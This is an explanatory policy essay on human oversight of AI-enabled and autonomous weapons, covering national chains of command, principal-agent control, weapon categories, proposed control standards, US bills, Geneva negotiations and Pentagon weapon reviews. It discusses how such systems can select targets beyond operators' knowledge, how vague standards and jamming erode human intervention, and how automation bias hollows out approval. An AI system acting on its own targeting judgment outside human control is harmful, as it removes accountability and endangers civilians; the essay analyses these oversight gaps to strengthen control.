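# Human oversight of AI-enabled weapons and the democratic chain of command

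## What a democratic chain of command requires

A democratic chain of command is the line of lawful authority that runs from voters, through the leaders they elect and the commanders under those leaders, to the person who uses force. Orders pass down this line, and each level must report and explain the results to the level above it. Democracies built these arrangements for human subordinates, who can misunderstand an order, object to it, or stand trial for what they did under it.

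AI-enabled weapons add software to the chain of command. Some are autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once a person activates them. The term also covers AI decision-support software that finds, ranks or recommends targets but leaves the formal decision to a person. Governments that adopt these tools generally maintain that the existing chain of command still applies. When President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security in June 2026, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) described a chain of command running "from the American people through their elected President to the warfighter". Whether a given weapon fits that description depends on what the chain must include, and democracies have structured theirs differently.

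### Three national chains

GovInfo's official text of the US statute, *TITLE 10—ARMED FORCES § 162*, sets out the chain of command. Unless the President directs otherwise, it runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense (also styled Secretary of War since September 2025) and from the Secretary to the commander of a combatant command. Combatant commands are the headquarters that run US operations in a region of the world or in a field such as space. Their commanders answer to the President and the Secretary for the missions they receive. To carry out those missions, they may employ forces as they consider necessary, set the chain of command below them, pass command functions to subordinates, suspend those subordinates and convene courts-martial. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officer, may relay orders and oversee the commands but gains no command authority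 by doing so.

Congress has authority over the military but is outside the chain of command. Blankshain (2020), in *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners*, quotes the scholar Mackubin Owens as saying that the President and the Secretary control the use of force, including strategy and rules of engagement, while Congress controls the size, equipment and organisation of the forces. Congress therefore shares in decisions about buying autonomous weapons, even where it has no part in decisions about using them.

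British ministers act under the royal prerogative, a set of powers that formally belong to the monarch and need no Act of Parliament. *'Unconventional Practices'*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, explains that the prime minister and Cabinet can order an attack without a vote. Voters control the decision indirectly. A UK parliamentary committee report ties the power to the government's ability to keep the confidence of the elected House of Commons.

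Tony Blair let the Commons vote before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and many people concluded that a convention now required such votes. In 2013 the Commons refused David Cameron's plan to bomb Syria, and Cameron did not go ahead, although he had the legal power to do so. In 2018 Theresa May attacked Syrian chemical weapons facilities without a vote, on humanitarian grounds, according to the Institute for Government's *Parliamentary approval for military action*. According to the RUSI commentary, the supposed convention is a looser practice, and Blair and Cameron turned to Parliament because their political positions were weak.

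Germany gives its elected federal parliament, the Bundestag, a place in the chain of command. Under the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008* (2008), the government needs the Bundestag's consent before it sends soldiers into an expected armed conflict. In imminent danger it may send them provisionally, but it must then bring the matter to the Bundestag without delay and recall them if the Bundestag asks. The Bundestag can refuse a deployment but cannot start one, and the government settles the details and keeps operational command. Consent is still required if a NATO ally is attacked, according to Bundestag Research Services' *Parliamentary authorization of the deployment of armed forces abroad* (2025), though alliance obligations leave little political room for refusal. If Germany itself is attacked, the parliamentary resolution that declares a state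 of defence also authorises the use of the forces.

The 2008 case is relevant to targeting software because it concerned unarmed aircraft that could direct fighter jets. In early 2003, German soldiers made up about a third of the crews on these NATO radar aircraft, which watched Turkish airspace during the Iraq war. The government called the flights routine surveillance and did not seek the Bundestag's consent. Although nobody fired a shot, the court found that the government had violated the Bundestag's rights, because there was a concrete expectation that the soldiers would become involved in fighting. Helping others find targets can evidently be enough to require consent. But the court's test refers to soldiers, and the case did not require the judges to consider a weapon that operates with no soldiers nearby.

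### Why elected leaders monitor their armed forces

A military strong enough to protect a society is also strong enough to threaten it. Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong?*, calls this the central concern of the field of civil–military relations. A coup is the extreme case. In settled democracies, the more common and less severe worry is that officers may get the policy they prefer by exaggerating risks, narrowing the options they present, or carrying out an order half-heartedly.

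Feaver (2003), in *Armed servants*, uses the principal-agent model from economics to explain how civilians control the military. A principal wants something done and hires an agent who knows more about how to do it. Voters are principals to the government, and the government is principal to the military. An agent who does what the principal wants is "working", and one who does something else is "shirking", even if they work hard at it. The article *Agency Theory* compares the civilian's position with that of a car owner who has to take a mechanic's word for which repairs are necessary. In Feaver's account, whether soldiers obey depends on how closely their preferences match those of the civilians, how likely the civilians are to notice shirking, and whether the civilians would punish it.

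Samuel Huntington, whose 1957 book Feaver set out to replace, relied instead on professionalism: civilians give officers autonomy in military matters, and officers stay out of politics. Feaver keeps professional honour in the model, but as one influence among several. Close monitoring can also harm strategy. Blankshain cites Risa Brooks's study of planning for Iraq after the 2003 invasion, in which heavy-handed civilian oversight secured compliance but cut short the discussion that good strategy needed.

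These requirements hold even if civilians judge no better than soldiers. As Feaver writes, "In a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong."

A weapon that selects its own targets fits the principal-agent model badly. It can depart from what the principal wanted, but the prospect of detection or punishment does not deter it, so monitoring and sanctions have to work on the people who design it, approve it, launch it or accept its recommendations. An officer who relies on software that nobody in the headquarters can inspect also becomes a principal who cannot check the agent's work, and has to report to civilians who know even less.

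### The four tests in an ordinary air strike

Whether the line from voters to the use of force is intact comes down to four tests:

- Authority: who may order this use of force, and did that person order it?
- Information: do the people in the line understand what they are ordering or doing?
- Intervention: can they refuse it or stop it?
- Answerability: who must explain it afterwards, and who can sanction them?

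The Royal Air Force strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen in January 2024, carried out alongside US forces, show how a democratic chain of command ordinarily works. Rishi Sunak authorised them as prime minister and, as the New Statesman reported, had no legal duty to seek a parliamentary vote. Authority narrows at each step below the prime minister. In a strike of this kind, a commander may approve attacks only within the mission and rules of engagement that ministers have accepted, and a pilot may attack only what the commander has assigned.

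Nobody in such a chain of command knows everything. Ministers know the purpose, the kinds of target, the legal advice and the estimated risk to civilians. Targeting staff know why analysts believe that a particular building stores drones. The pilot knows what the aircraft's sensors show in the last few minutes. The information test is whether each of them knows enough for the decision they have to make. In the Yemen case, the government also briefed Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, and the shadow defence secretary before the attack.

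Until a pilot releases the bombs, ministers can cancel the mission, a commander can recall the aircraft, and the pilot can turn back. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians in war, obliges its parties to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. After release it is usually too late to stop the attack, but by then the bombs are seconds from a target that people chose.

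Afterwards the pilot reports to the commander, who can start disciplinary proceedings, and the commander reports to ministers, who answer to Parliament. The Commons debated the strikes the following Monday, and Sunak accepted that "Parliament is responsible for holding me to account for them."

A strike that passes all four tests may still hit the wrong building. Passing them means only that identifiable people made the decision, had a real chance to prevent the error, and must explain it.

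### How each kind of weapon strains the tests

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense policy on autonomy in weapon systems, defines the most widely used categories. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A familiar example is the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991, whose operation an essay in the US magazine Providence describes step by step. The pilot picks out an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and fires. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it.

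The pilot keeps authority here, but what the operator knew when selecting the target may be out of date by the time the weapon arrives. The problem is worse when the operator selects a group of targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade launching a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original group would be liable if the drones did so unlawfully.

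An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can halt it. The Phalanx gun, which many navies mount on warships to shoot down incoming missiles, works this way in its automatic mode. The power to halt the weapon is of little use if the operator notices a mistake too late, and a sailor may have only a few seconds to notice that the gun is tracking a friendly aircraft.

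DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the US definition of an autonomous weapon, which covers both these supervised weapons and weapons with no supervisor. Israel's Harpy, a drone that finds and destroys enemy radar transmitters, has arguably met this definition since the early 1990s. Its commander approves a category of target in advance, without knowing which radar the drone will strike or what will be next to that radar. Russia's V2U, deployed in February 2025, reportedly uses AI to select and attack targets where jamming has cut all radio contact.

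Such weapons make every test harder to meet, because the decisions that matter come before launch. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that searching for the person responsible at the moment of use will too often fail, and that investigators should look back through training, testing and design, as they do after an air crash. This is a sensible way to find causes, but it spreads responsibility over many people, few of whom gave an order or answer to a legislature.

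AI decision support causes a less visible problem. Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems helped analysts generate target lists, and a person could still approve or reject each target, so authority and intervention are intact on paper. But Khachatryan, in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, points out that targeting algorithms can cut the decision cycle from days to minutes or seconds, often without giving reasons a commander could question. Those conditions encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports a similar complaint from critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026. Decision support may therefore fail the information test more badly than a Harpy does, if the Harpy's commander knows the area well and the officer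 approving an AI-generated target knows only a score on a screen.

Some products fit none of these categories. The US company Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan, test and carry out multi-step tasks alongside military staff. Just Security could not say where it would fall under the US directive.

### What the "loop" labels leave out

Public debate usually sorts weapons by a person's role in a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack, and attacking. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person approves, which roughly matches the semi-autonomous category. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a supervisor stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises it after activation.

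The labels are convenient, but which one applies depends on where one draws the loop. In the Providence essay's example, the AMRAAM has a human in the loop if the loop includes the pilot's decision to fire, but not if it covers only the missile's own search and interception.

Labels such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" can blur the difference between what a weapon can do and what its users let it do. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. Its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack, so users could turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an operator-supervised one by changing a procedure. Outsiders may be unable to tell which procedure applied. In Libya, government forces reportedly used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, without a data link to an operator, against retreating fighters. Some analysts called the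 drone fully autonomous, which its manufacturer disputes.

Having an officer in the loop satisfies only part of one test, which is whether the officer can intervene. An officer who approves a recommendation every 20 seconds is in the loop, but a legislator can't tell from that whether the officer understood the recommendation, had authority over that kind of target, or will ever have to explain the result.

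According to Providence, US policy has committed to keeping a human in the loop only for nuclear weapons, in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. For all other weapons, the standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the US government has deliberately left without a fixed meaning. US officials nonetheless often assure audiences that policy always keeps a human in the loop.

### Law, legitimacy and effectiveness

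People who say that humans must oversee AI-enabled weapons may be making a claim about law, democracy or winning wars. Each claim needs different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

The legal case for human responsibility is strong, but it does not establish that a human must approve every target. The laws of war require people to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. Khachatryan stresses that an algorithm cannot form intent or appear before a court, so responsibility must stay with humans. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly called in a resolution for safeguards that keep human judgment and control in military decisions, but such resolutions do not bind states.

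Domestic law may not fill the gap. Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the executive can rewrite, and the President ordered an update within 90 days (White House, *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11*, 2026). In the same month, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). He would have had little reason to do so if existing statutes had plainly settled the matter.

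Democratic legitimacy is a separate requirement. The German radar flights harmed nobody, but the government still lacked the authority to order them. A general who ordered an accurate and humane strike without authority would also have broken the chain of command. Because the requirement concerns who has the right to decide, it would still apply if software were proven to pick targets better than officers do. Meeting it also takes more than a declaration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) observed that the June memorandum makes commanders and agency heads personally accountable for its bans on censorship and unauthorised surveillance, but sets up no dedicated oversight body or reporting duty to enforce them.

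The evidence is mixed on whether human control makes weapons more effective. Commanders have reason to want control over weapons that an enemy might hack or that might behave unexpectedly in new surroundings. But human approval takes time and usually needs a radio link. A Phalanx gun that waited for permission before each burst would not protect the ship. The captain can still check what else is in the air, decide when to switch the gun to automatic, and answer for that decision.

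## Choosing the rule on human control

A ship's captain can answer for an automatic gun that fires only at missiles heading for the ship. Answering for a weapon that flies off to find targets is harder, and governments disagree about how much control people must keep over it. Campaigners and many states want "meaningful human control". The US Department of Defense requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Britain prefers "context-appropriate human involvement". In 2026 two members of the US Congress proposed "ultimate human responsibility" and "human command responsibility". A drone that meets one of these standards may violate another, despite their similar wording.

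### What each standard forbids and permits

States have never agreed on a definition of meaningful human control. Its supporters believe that people must keep real control over each use of force, and that a weapon should be illegal if it makes such control impossible. Their underlying worry is that whoever launches an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, as with the Harpy. This concern appears in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) by Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons aimed at people and sets rules on meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) accepts a term other than "meaningful human control", provided the text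 prohibits systems that inherently lack such control.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, also calls for meaningful human control, but asks for less than the phrase may suggest. Its delegate argued at a Geneva meeting in September 2026 that the laws of war do not necessarily require people to control the weapon directly, but that people must control its effects in each attack (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, machine transcript). The Red Cross would ban the weapons that make this hardest, and limit the others by type of target, length of operation, area and number of attacks. It also wants autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A house that soldiers are using, by contrast, may return to civilian use before the weapon reaches it.

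Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban any category of weapon. Officials decide what is appropriate for each weapon and situation, partly through a senior-level review before fielding. The US military favours the wording because it allows the human role to vary. For example, a commander may exercise judgment before launching a weapon that nobody can steer or stop afterwards. The standard would still exclude a weapon whose commander has no sound basis for deciding when to launch it.

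Britain's standard comes from a 2022 Ministry of Defence policy on military AI, which opposes weapons that lack context-appropriate human involvement across their lifecycle. "Involvement" is looser than "control", since an engineer who tests a weapon is involved with it without controlling its use. At the September meeting, the British delegate argued that a rule focused on one moment would miss other ways of keeping a weapon lawful, including governing its design and limiting where forces may use it. Britain's standard therefore allows a weapon to attack without further approval if people have set suitable limits in advance.

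Senator Mark Kelly took a more detailed approach in a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The bill defines ultimate human responsibility as a commander's or operator's ability to exercise "informed human agency". That person must be able to understand the situation in which the weapon operates, "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" its use of force, and ensure it complies with the law. A weapon able to select and attack targets without supervision could not enter service until the Pentagon's chief weapons tester had certified that it met the standard.

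Kelly's definition has a gap because it qualifies the power to supervise and intervene with the words "when appropriate given system design". The same words qualify the design requirements for supervision, shutdown and manual control. A manufacturer that builds a drone without a radio link could argue that supervision is not appropriate for that design. Manufacturers would then be able to weaken the rule through the design choices it is supposed to constrain.

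Representative Don Beyer's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) requires "human command responsibility" whenever US forces use an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled system to apply force. The bill never defines the phrase, which lawyers could easily confuse with command responsibility, a commander's criminal liability for subordinates' crimes. It sets three substantive requirements. The military must identify each person responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. Any decision to kill with such a system must involve "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". For five years after enactment, a commander or operator must also verify any target with a second source, or with data that does not come exclusively from AI.

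The "or" in Beyer's second procedure means that oversight alone would satisfy it, so the bill does not require a person to approve every attack. The requirement to check targets is stricter, and it would apply to AI decision support as well as to autonomous weapons. The Secretary would also have to report to Congress how far the rule had prevented or delayed the use of force.

### One drone under five rules

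Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack any armoured vehicle it finds in a marked area for one hour. The commander has good reason to expect enemy tanks there but has not seen the vehicles the drone will find.

The drone counts as an autonomous weapon. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Geneva experts, drew the relevant distinction in a session that the United Nations transcribed. If the attackers identify a particular formation themselves, they have chosen a specific group of targets. If they name only a class of target and the system decides which objects in that class to attack, the system is autonomous. In den Bosch added that the test is what the system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for.

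| Standard | If the operator keeps a radio link | If the link ends at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control, as the Red Cross interprets it | Allowed if people can anticipate and limit the effects | Allowed only where conditions are unlikely to change within the hour |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Allowed if officials accept the human role as appropriate | Allowed on the same condition |
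| Context-appropriate human involvement | Allowed with suitable limits | Allowed if the limits set before launch suit the place |
| Ultimate human responsibility (Kelly) | Allowed once certified, if the operator can understand and stop the drone | Depends on whether supervision is "appropriate" for the design |
| Human command responsibility (Beyer) | Allowed if a person checks each target against a second source | Forbidden for five years, unless someone has checked every possible target before launch |

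Beyer's bill is the strictest for this drone, even though its central phrase is undefined. But after the five years, it would allow the drone to fly without a link as long as a person had overseen the decision to launch it.

The location matters as much as the link. An hour's search for tanks may endanger no civilians in an empty desert, but on a road through a town, "any armoured vehicle" could include an armoured ambulance or a van carrying cash, and a sensor that recognises armour may not distinguish these from tanks. Under the Red Cross's approach, the commander would then have to narrow the target description or choose a different weapon. The approach would also limit how many attacks the drone could make. A drone that destroys itself on impact can make only one, but a drone that carries several missiles would need a set limit.

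Conditions can also change after launch. Norway's delegate objected to a draft sentence that seemed to treat a decision before activation as enough, because Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians. If refugees enter the marked area after 20 minutes, the commander's first assessment is out of date. The commander can recall the drone if there is a link to it, but otherwise can only rely on the mission lasting no more than an hour.

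### The dispute over vague wording

Most of these standards leave someone in the military to decide how much control is enough, and critics expect armed forces to meet them on paper but not in practice. In Geneva, Sri Lanka's delegate called "indirect" control a loophole because it would let machines attack without real-time supervision. The delegate also warned that militaries could cite "operational context" to justify lowering the standard.

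Pakistan's delegate made a sharper point, that a commander can act carefully without being able to intervene. A commander might study the map, judge in good faith that the area is clear, and launch the drone. If the rule requires only diligence, the commander has complied, even if nobody could have stopped the drone when a bus appeared. A standard based on judgment can therefore meet the information test but fail the intervention test.

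In July 2024, an earlier Geneva draft addressed token control by extending the description of autonomous weapons to those that need only "nominal human input" once activated. An officer who approves targets without looking at them supplies only nominal input. Article 36 supported the clause as a guard against bad-faith interpretations, but the clause is missing from the description that the experts were using by December 2025.

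"Meaningful" is hardly more precise than "appropriate". Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* says the phrase does not specify what control involves, how much is enough, or who exercises it. The article recommends that governments specify when people make judgments during a weapon's life. Designers choose the training data and the layout of the operator's screen, commanders set the area and duration of a mission, and operators watch the weapon and can stop it. Operators may have the least control, because they get tired or cannot keep up with the machine. This description is more useful than the word "meaningful", but a government that relies on it must still name one person who answers for each attack.

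Defenders of flexible wording argue that a fixed rule would ban weapons that already protect people. Singapore's delegate gave the example of air defence, where an operator has no time to step in, as with the Phalanx gun. Finland's delegate observed that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call off the attack. A rule requiring human control until the moment of impact would therefore ban much more than autonomous weapons. Ukraine's delegate said that leaving control and judgment undefined could be a deliberate strategy, but one that states should adopt "with our eyes open".

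The air-defence argument is correct about rules that demand constant control, but few participants were asking for such a rule. Norway's delegate replied to Singapore that people need only be able to act on a judgment when the law requires them to make it. Legislators can also write an exception for air defence. Beyer's bill exempts missile defence systems, and Kelly's does not prohibit interceptors whose operational design includes human supervision.

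Exceptions need careful drafting, however. Beyer's exemption covers "a United States missile defense system", but it covers other interceptors only when an enemy uses weapons against the United States or its armed forces. If a US battery shot down drones over an ally's city, lawyers might have to argue about whether the battery counted as a missile defense system.

Jamming is a more serious problem for a fixed rule. If an enemy cuts the radio link, the operator can no longer stop an attack drone, so a rule requiring supervision would prohibit using the drone in places where an army might want it most. A government has to decide whether to accept that limit. Flexible wording lets ministers avoid making the decision in public, but it also makes it harder to judge later whether control existed.

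Numerical limits would make a flexible rule easier to check, because an inspector can compare them with the record of a mission but cannot easily measure whether judgment was "appropriate". The Red Cross noted that the measures under discussion in Geneva set no maximum area or length of operation. A defence ministry could set its own limits, such as one hour, ten square kilometres and two attacks before a commander must authorise the mission again. Norway's delegate described such a limit on attacks as a practical way to keep results in line with the commander's intent.

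### The experts' draft in Geneva

States have debated these choices for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties gave a Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) three years from 2024 to formulate, by consensus, elements of a possible instrument.

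By the end of 2025 the experts had a fairly detailed draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). Its central sentence stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. To achieve this, states should:

- operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
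- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make on its own;
- stop the system from significantly changing the parameters of its mission without human intervention;
- ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can deactivate or destroy itself;
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The armoured-vehicle drone could meet all of these without a radio link, as long as it shut itself down when the hour ended. The draft still goes further than just calling for judgment, because it lists things an outsider could look for. But it uses "should", which is weaker than "must", and the experts had agreed the wording only provisionally.

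At their final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the delegates argued over the word order of one phrase, which changed from "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel's delegate welcomed the change because the older phrase suggested continuing human control while the weapon operates. Pakistan's delegate disliked it because, if "human" describes only the judgment, a reader might conclude that a machine could control itself. Belgium's delegate considered even the older phrase a compromise, since many countries had begun by demanding meaningful human control.

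The experts adopted their report by consensus on the night of 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final text no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

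The loss of that last group of words weakens the information test in particular, because a commander cannot properly authorise a weapon whose behaviour is unpredictable and an investigator cannot explain a strike that left nothing to trace. Human Rights Watch also objected that the report narrowed its scope from all international law to the laws of war. A summary by In den Bosch in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript described the scope slightly more broadly, as "international law applicable in armed conflict".

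The chair made some cuts in search of a compromise. On 3 September, according to a UN transcript, In den Bosch announced the removal of an entire paragraph. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, but "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria regretted the deletion and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing and other issues. Switzerland's delegate called the remaining text a "minimum substantive basis" for going further.

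### Where the states stand

A majority of the convention's parties want a treaty. Jurist reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort for a binding protocol. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, which have a vote in its decisions. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in November, but that included states merely open to binding rules. Supporters argue that the existing laws of war were written without automated targeting in mind. Austria's delegate added that, without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way.

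Russia holds that existing law covers these weapons and sees no convincing case for new restrictions. Its delegate agreed that human control is important for compliance, but wanted to leave the "specific forms and methods" to each state. This would allow almost any government to declare that its weapons are under human control. Israel also considers existing law sufficient, and Turkey opposed using the experts' work as a step towards a binding treaty.

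The United States prefers voluntary norms, but its delegate accepted three measures as always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the weapon's expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. The delegate also objected that a draft requiring only that people "can" limit the effects was too weak. However, the United States would require forces to monitor, redirect or cancel an attack only "to the extent feasible", which could remove the duty altogether for a drone without a communications link.

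Britain, Australia and Canada were closer on substance to the United States than to the states seeking strict rules. Australia's delegate said that control and human judgment are a means of complying with the law, not a separate obligation, and rejected any wording that would require the listed measures in all circumstances. Canada's delegate also denied that the measures were cumulative obligations. Britain praised the report and wanted to continue work under the convention, but did not call for a treaty.

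China does not fit neatly into any of these camps. Its delegate called human control a core element and, along with Pakistan and African states, backed the older word order, but objected to naming duration and geographical scope as limits. A government can evidently favour the stronger phrase while resisting measures that would specify what it requires.

### Why the review conference agreed only to "elaborate"

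The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what should follow. A clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within one year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed. Løvold writes for a newsletter that supports a treaty and relied partly on reports from a closed meeting, but gives specifics about each draft.

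By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, meaning that states still disputed them. On Friday, the new version was for a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Supporters of a treaty then gave up the guarantee that the result would be a protocol and accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the second phrase was gone.

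The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028, but postponed deciding whether it would be binding. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, called the result a significant step forward. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that Thöni expected the process to establish which weapons the laws of war forbid and which states could regulate.

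Consensus produced this result because any party could block a decision. Russia could accept a conference that ended without a mandate. The majority had more to lose, because it would have had nothing to show for years of work, so it made most of the concessions. A majority of 70 or even 120 parties would have faced the same difficulty. The new mandate also requires decisions "by consensus", so a state that rejected the word "negotiate" in 2026 can reject a binding text in 2028.

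Thöni's view has some merit. Consensus kept Russia, China and the United States in the talks, and in September all three accepted a text calling for control and human judgment. A treaty written without the main military powers might have less influence on the weapons they build. But their agreement has limited value if each can decide for itself what the text requires.

### What the General Assembly could do instead

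The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single country has a veto. It could convene a conference to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons and let the conference adopt the text by majority. There are precedents. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international arms sales, and the Assembly adopted the treaty by vote a few days later. In 2016 the Assembly called a conference to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons, and the conference adopted a treaty the following year.

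The nuclear treaty also shows that a majority can impose little on the states that matter most, because a treaty binds only the countries that join and no nuclear-armed state has joined that one. Russia has called discussion of autonomous weapons outside the Geneva convention counterproductive, and Britain describes the convention as uniquely suited to the task. An Assembly treaty would probably begin without several leading producers of these weapons. It could still include a clear prohibition and measurable limits, and its members could refuse to buy weapons that break them. States that want rules must choose between a stronger treaty that fewer military powers would join and a weaker one that more of them might sign.

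### Control without an elected body

Neither route would necessarily give voters any say. All the standards concern what a person must know or be able to do when using a weapon, and none requires that person to answer to an elected body. The Geneva draft calls for a "responsible chain of human command and control", and Stop Killer Robots insisted in March 2026 that such chains must always be human. But a dictator's officers can also form a human chain of command, and they could comply with every measure in the draft by setting a time limit, restricting the targets and investigating mistakes internally.

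An agreement among 128 states could hardly require them to hold elections. China's delegate objected even to the word "responsible", calling it subjective and arguing that states understand it differently and that legal obligations are internal affairs. A democracy therefore has to establish in its own law the link between human control of these weapons and elected officials.

The two American bills do this only in part. Kelly's would require regular reports to the congressional defence committees on autonomous weapons in development or service, while Beyer's calls for a single report on how the procedures are working. The Secretary of Defense would submit the reports under both bills. Under Beyer's bill, the military would have to identify who authorised each use of force, but it would not have to give Congress the names.

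## Reviewing and approving a weapon before it is fielded

A rule on human control has little effect unless someone checks each weapon against it, and some of those checks must happen before troops receive the weapon. If designers leave out a way to stop a drone in flight, a commander cannot add one on the day of the mission. The United States relies on a senior-level review under Directive 3000.09. Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in 2012. The latest version known to be public, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect that January.

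### Which weapons need a senior review

Under the directive, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. This also applies to weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, and to older weapons later made autonomous. The drone sent to attack any armoured vehicle in a marked area would need both approvals.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

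- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only materiel (military equipment, as opposed to people);
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by targeting only materiel;
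- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, for example by disabling electronics.

The Phalanx gun falls under the second exemption. The third is looser, because it does not require the attack to be sudden or massed. An approaching boat is arguably materiel even if it has a crew, so a gun that kills people could perhaps go on an uncrewed vessel without any senior review.

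Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and approval through the ordinary acquisition process. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones or any system that is not a weapon.

The military service or agency that wants the weapon has to submit it for review, so it makes the first judgment about whether the weapon is exempt. It can ask for advice from a working group of officials from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and testing offices and the Joint Staff. The directive also calls for a written record of each exemption, before formal development and again before fielding.

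### Who signs and what they verify

Formal development begins when a programme moves from maturing its technology to engineering the weapon. Fielding means making the weapon available for operations, even if the department still calls it a prototype. All three officials named for each stage must approve.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
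| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate human judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations with the real controls, training and doctrine confirm this |
| Limits and bystanders | The weapon will stay within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask the operator; the design accounts for risks to non-targets | Operators can use the weapon with appropriate care and within the laws of war |
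| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Protections against accidents, tampering and hacking are in place, and someone monitors for new risks |
| Testing | Adequate plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow the department's principles | Use of the AI will be consistent with them |
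| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The under secretaries are civilians whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, so the decision rests partly with people close to elected leaders. They judge mostly plans at the first stage and should have evidence by the second. If they refuse approval, the department cannot develop or field the weapon.

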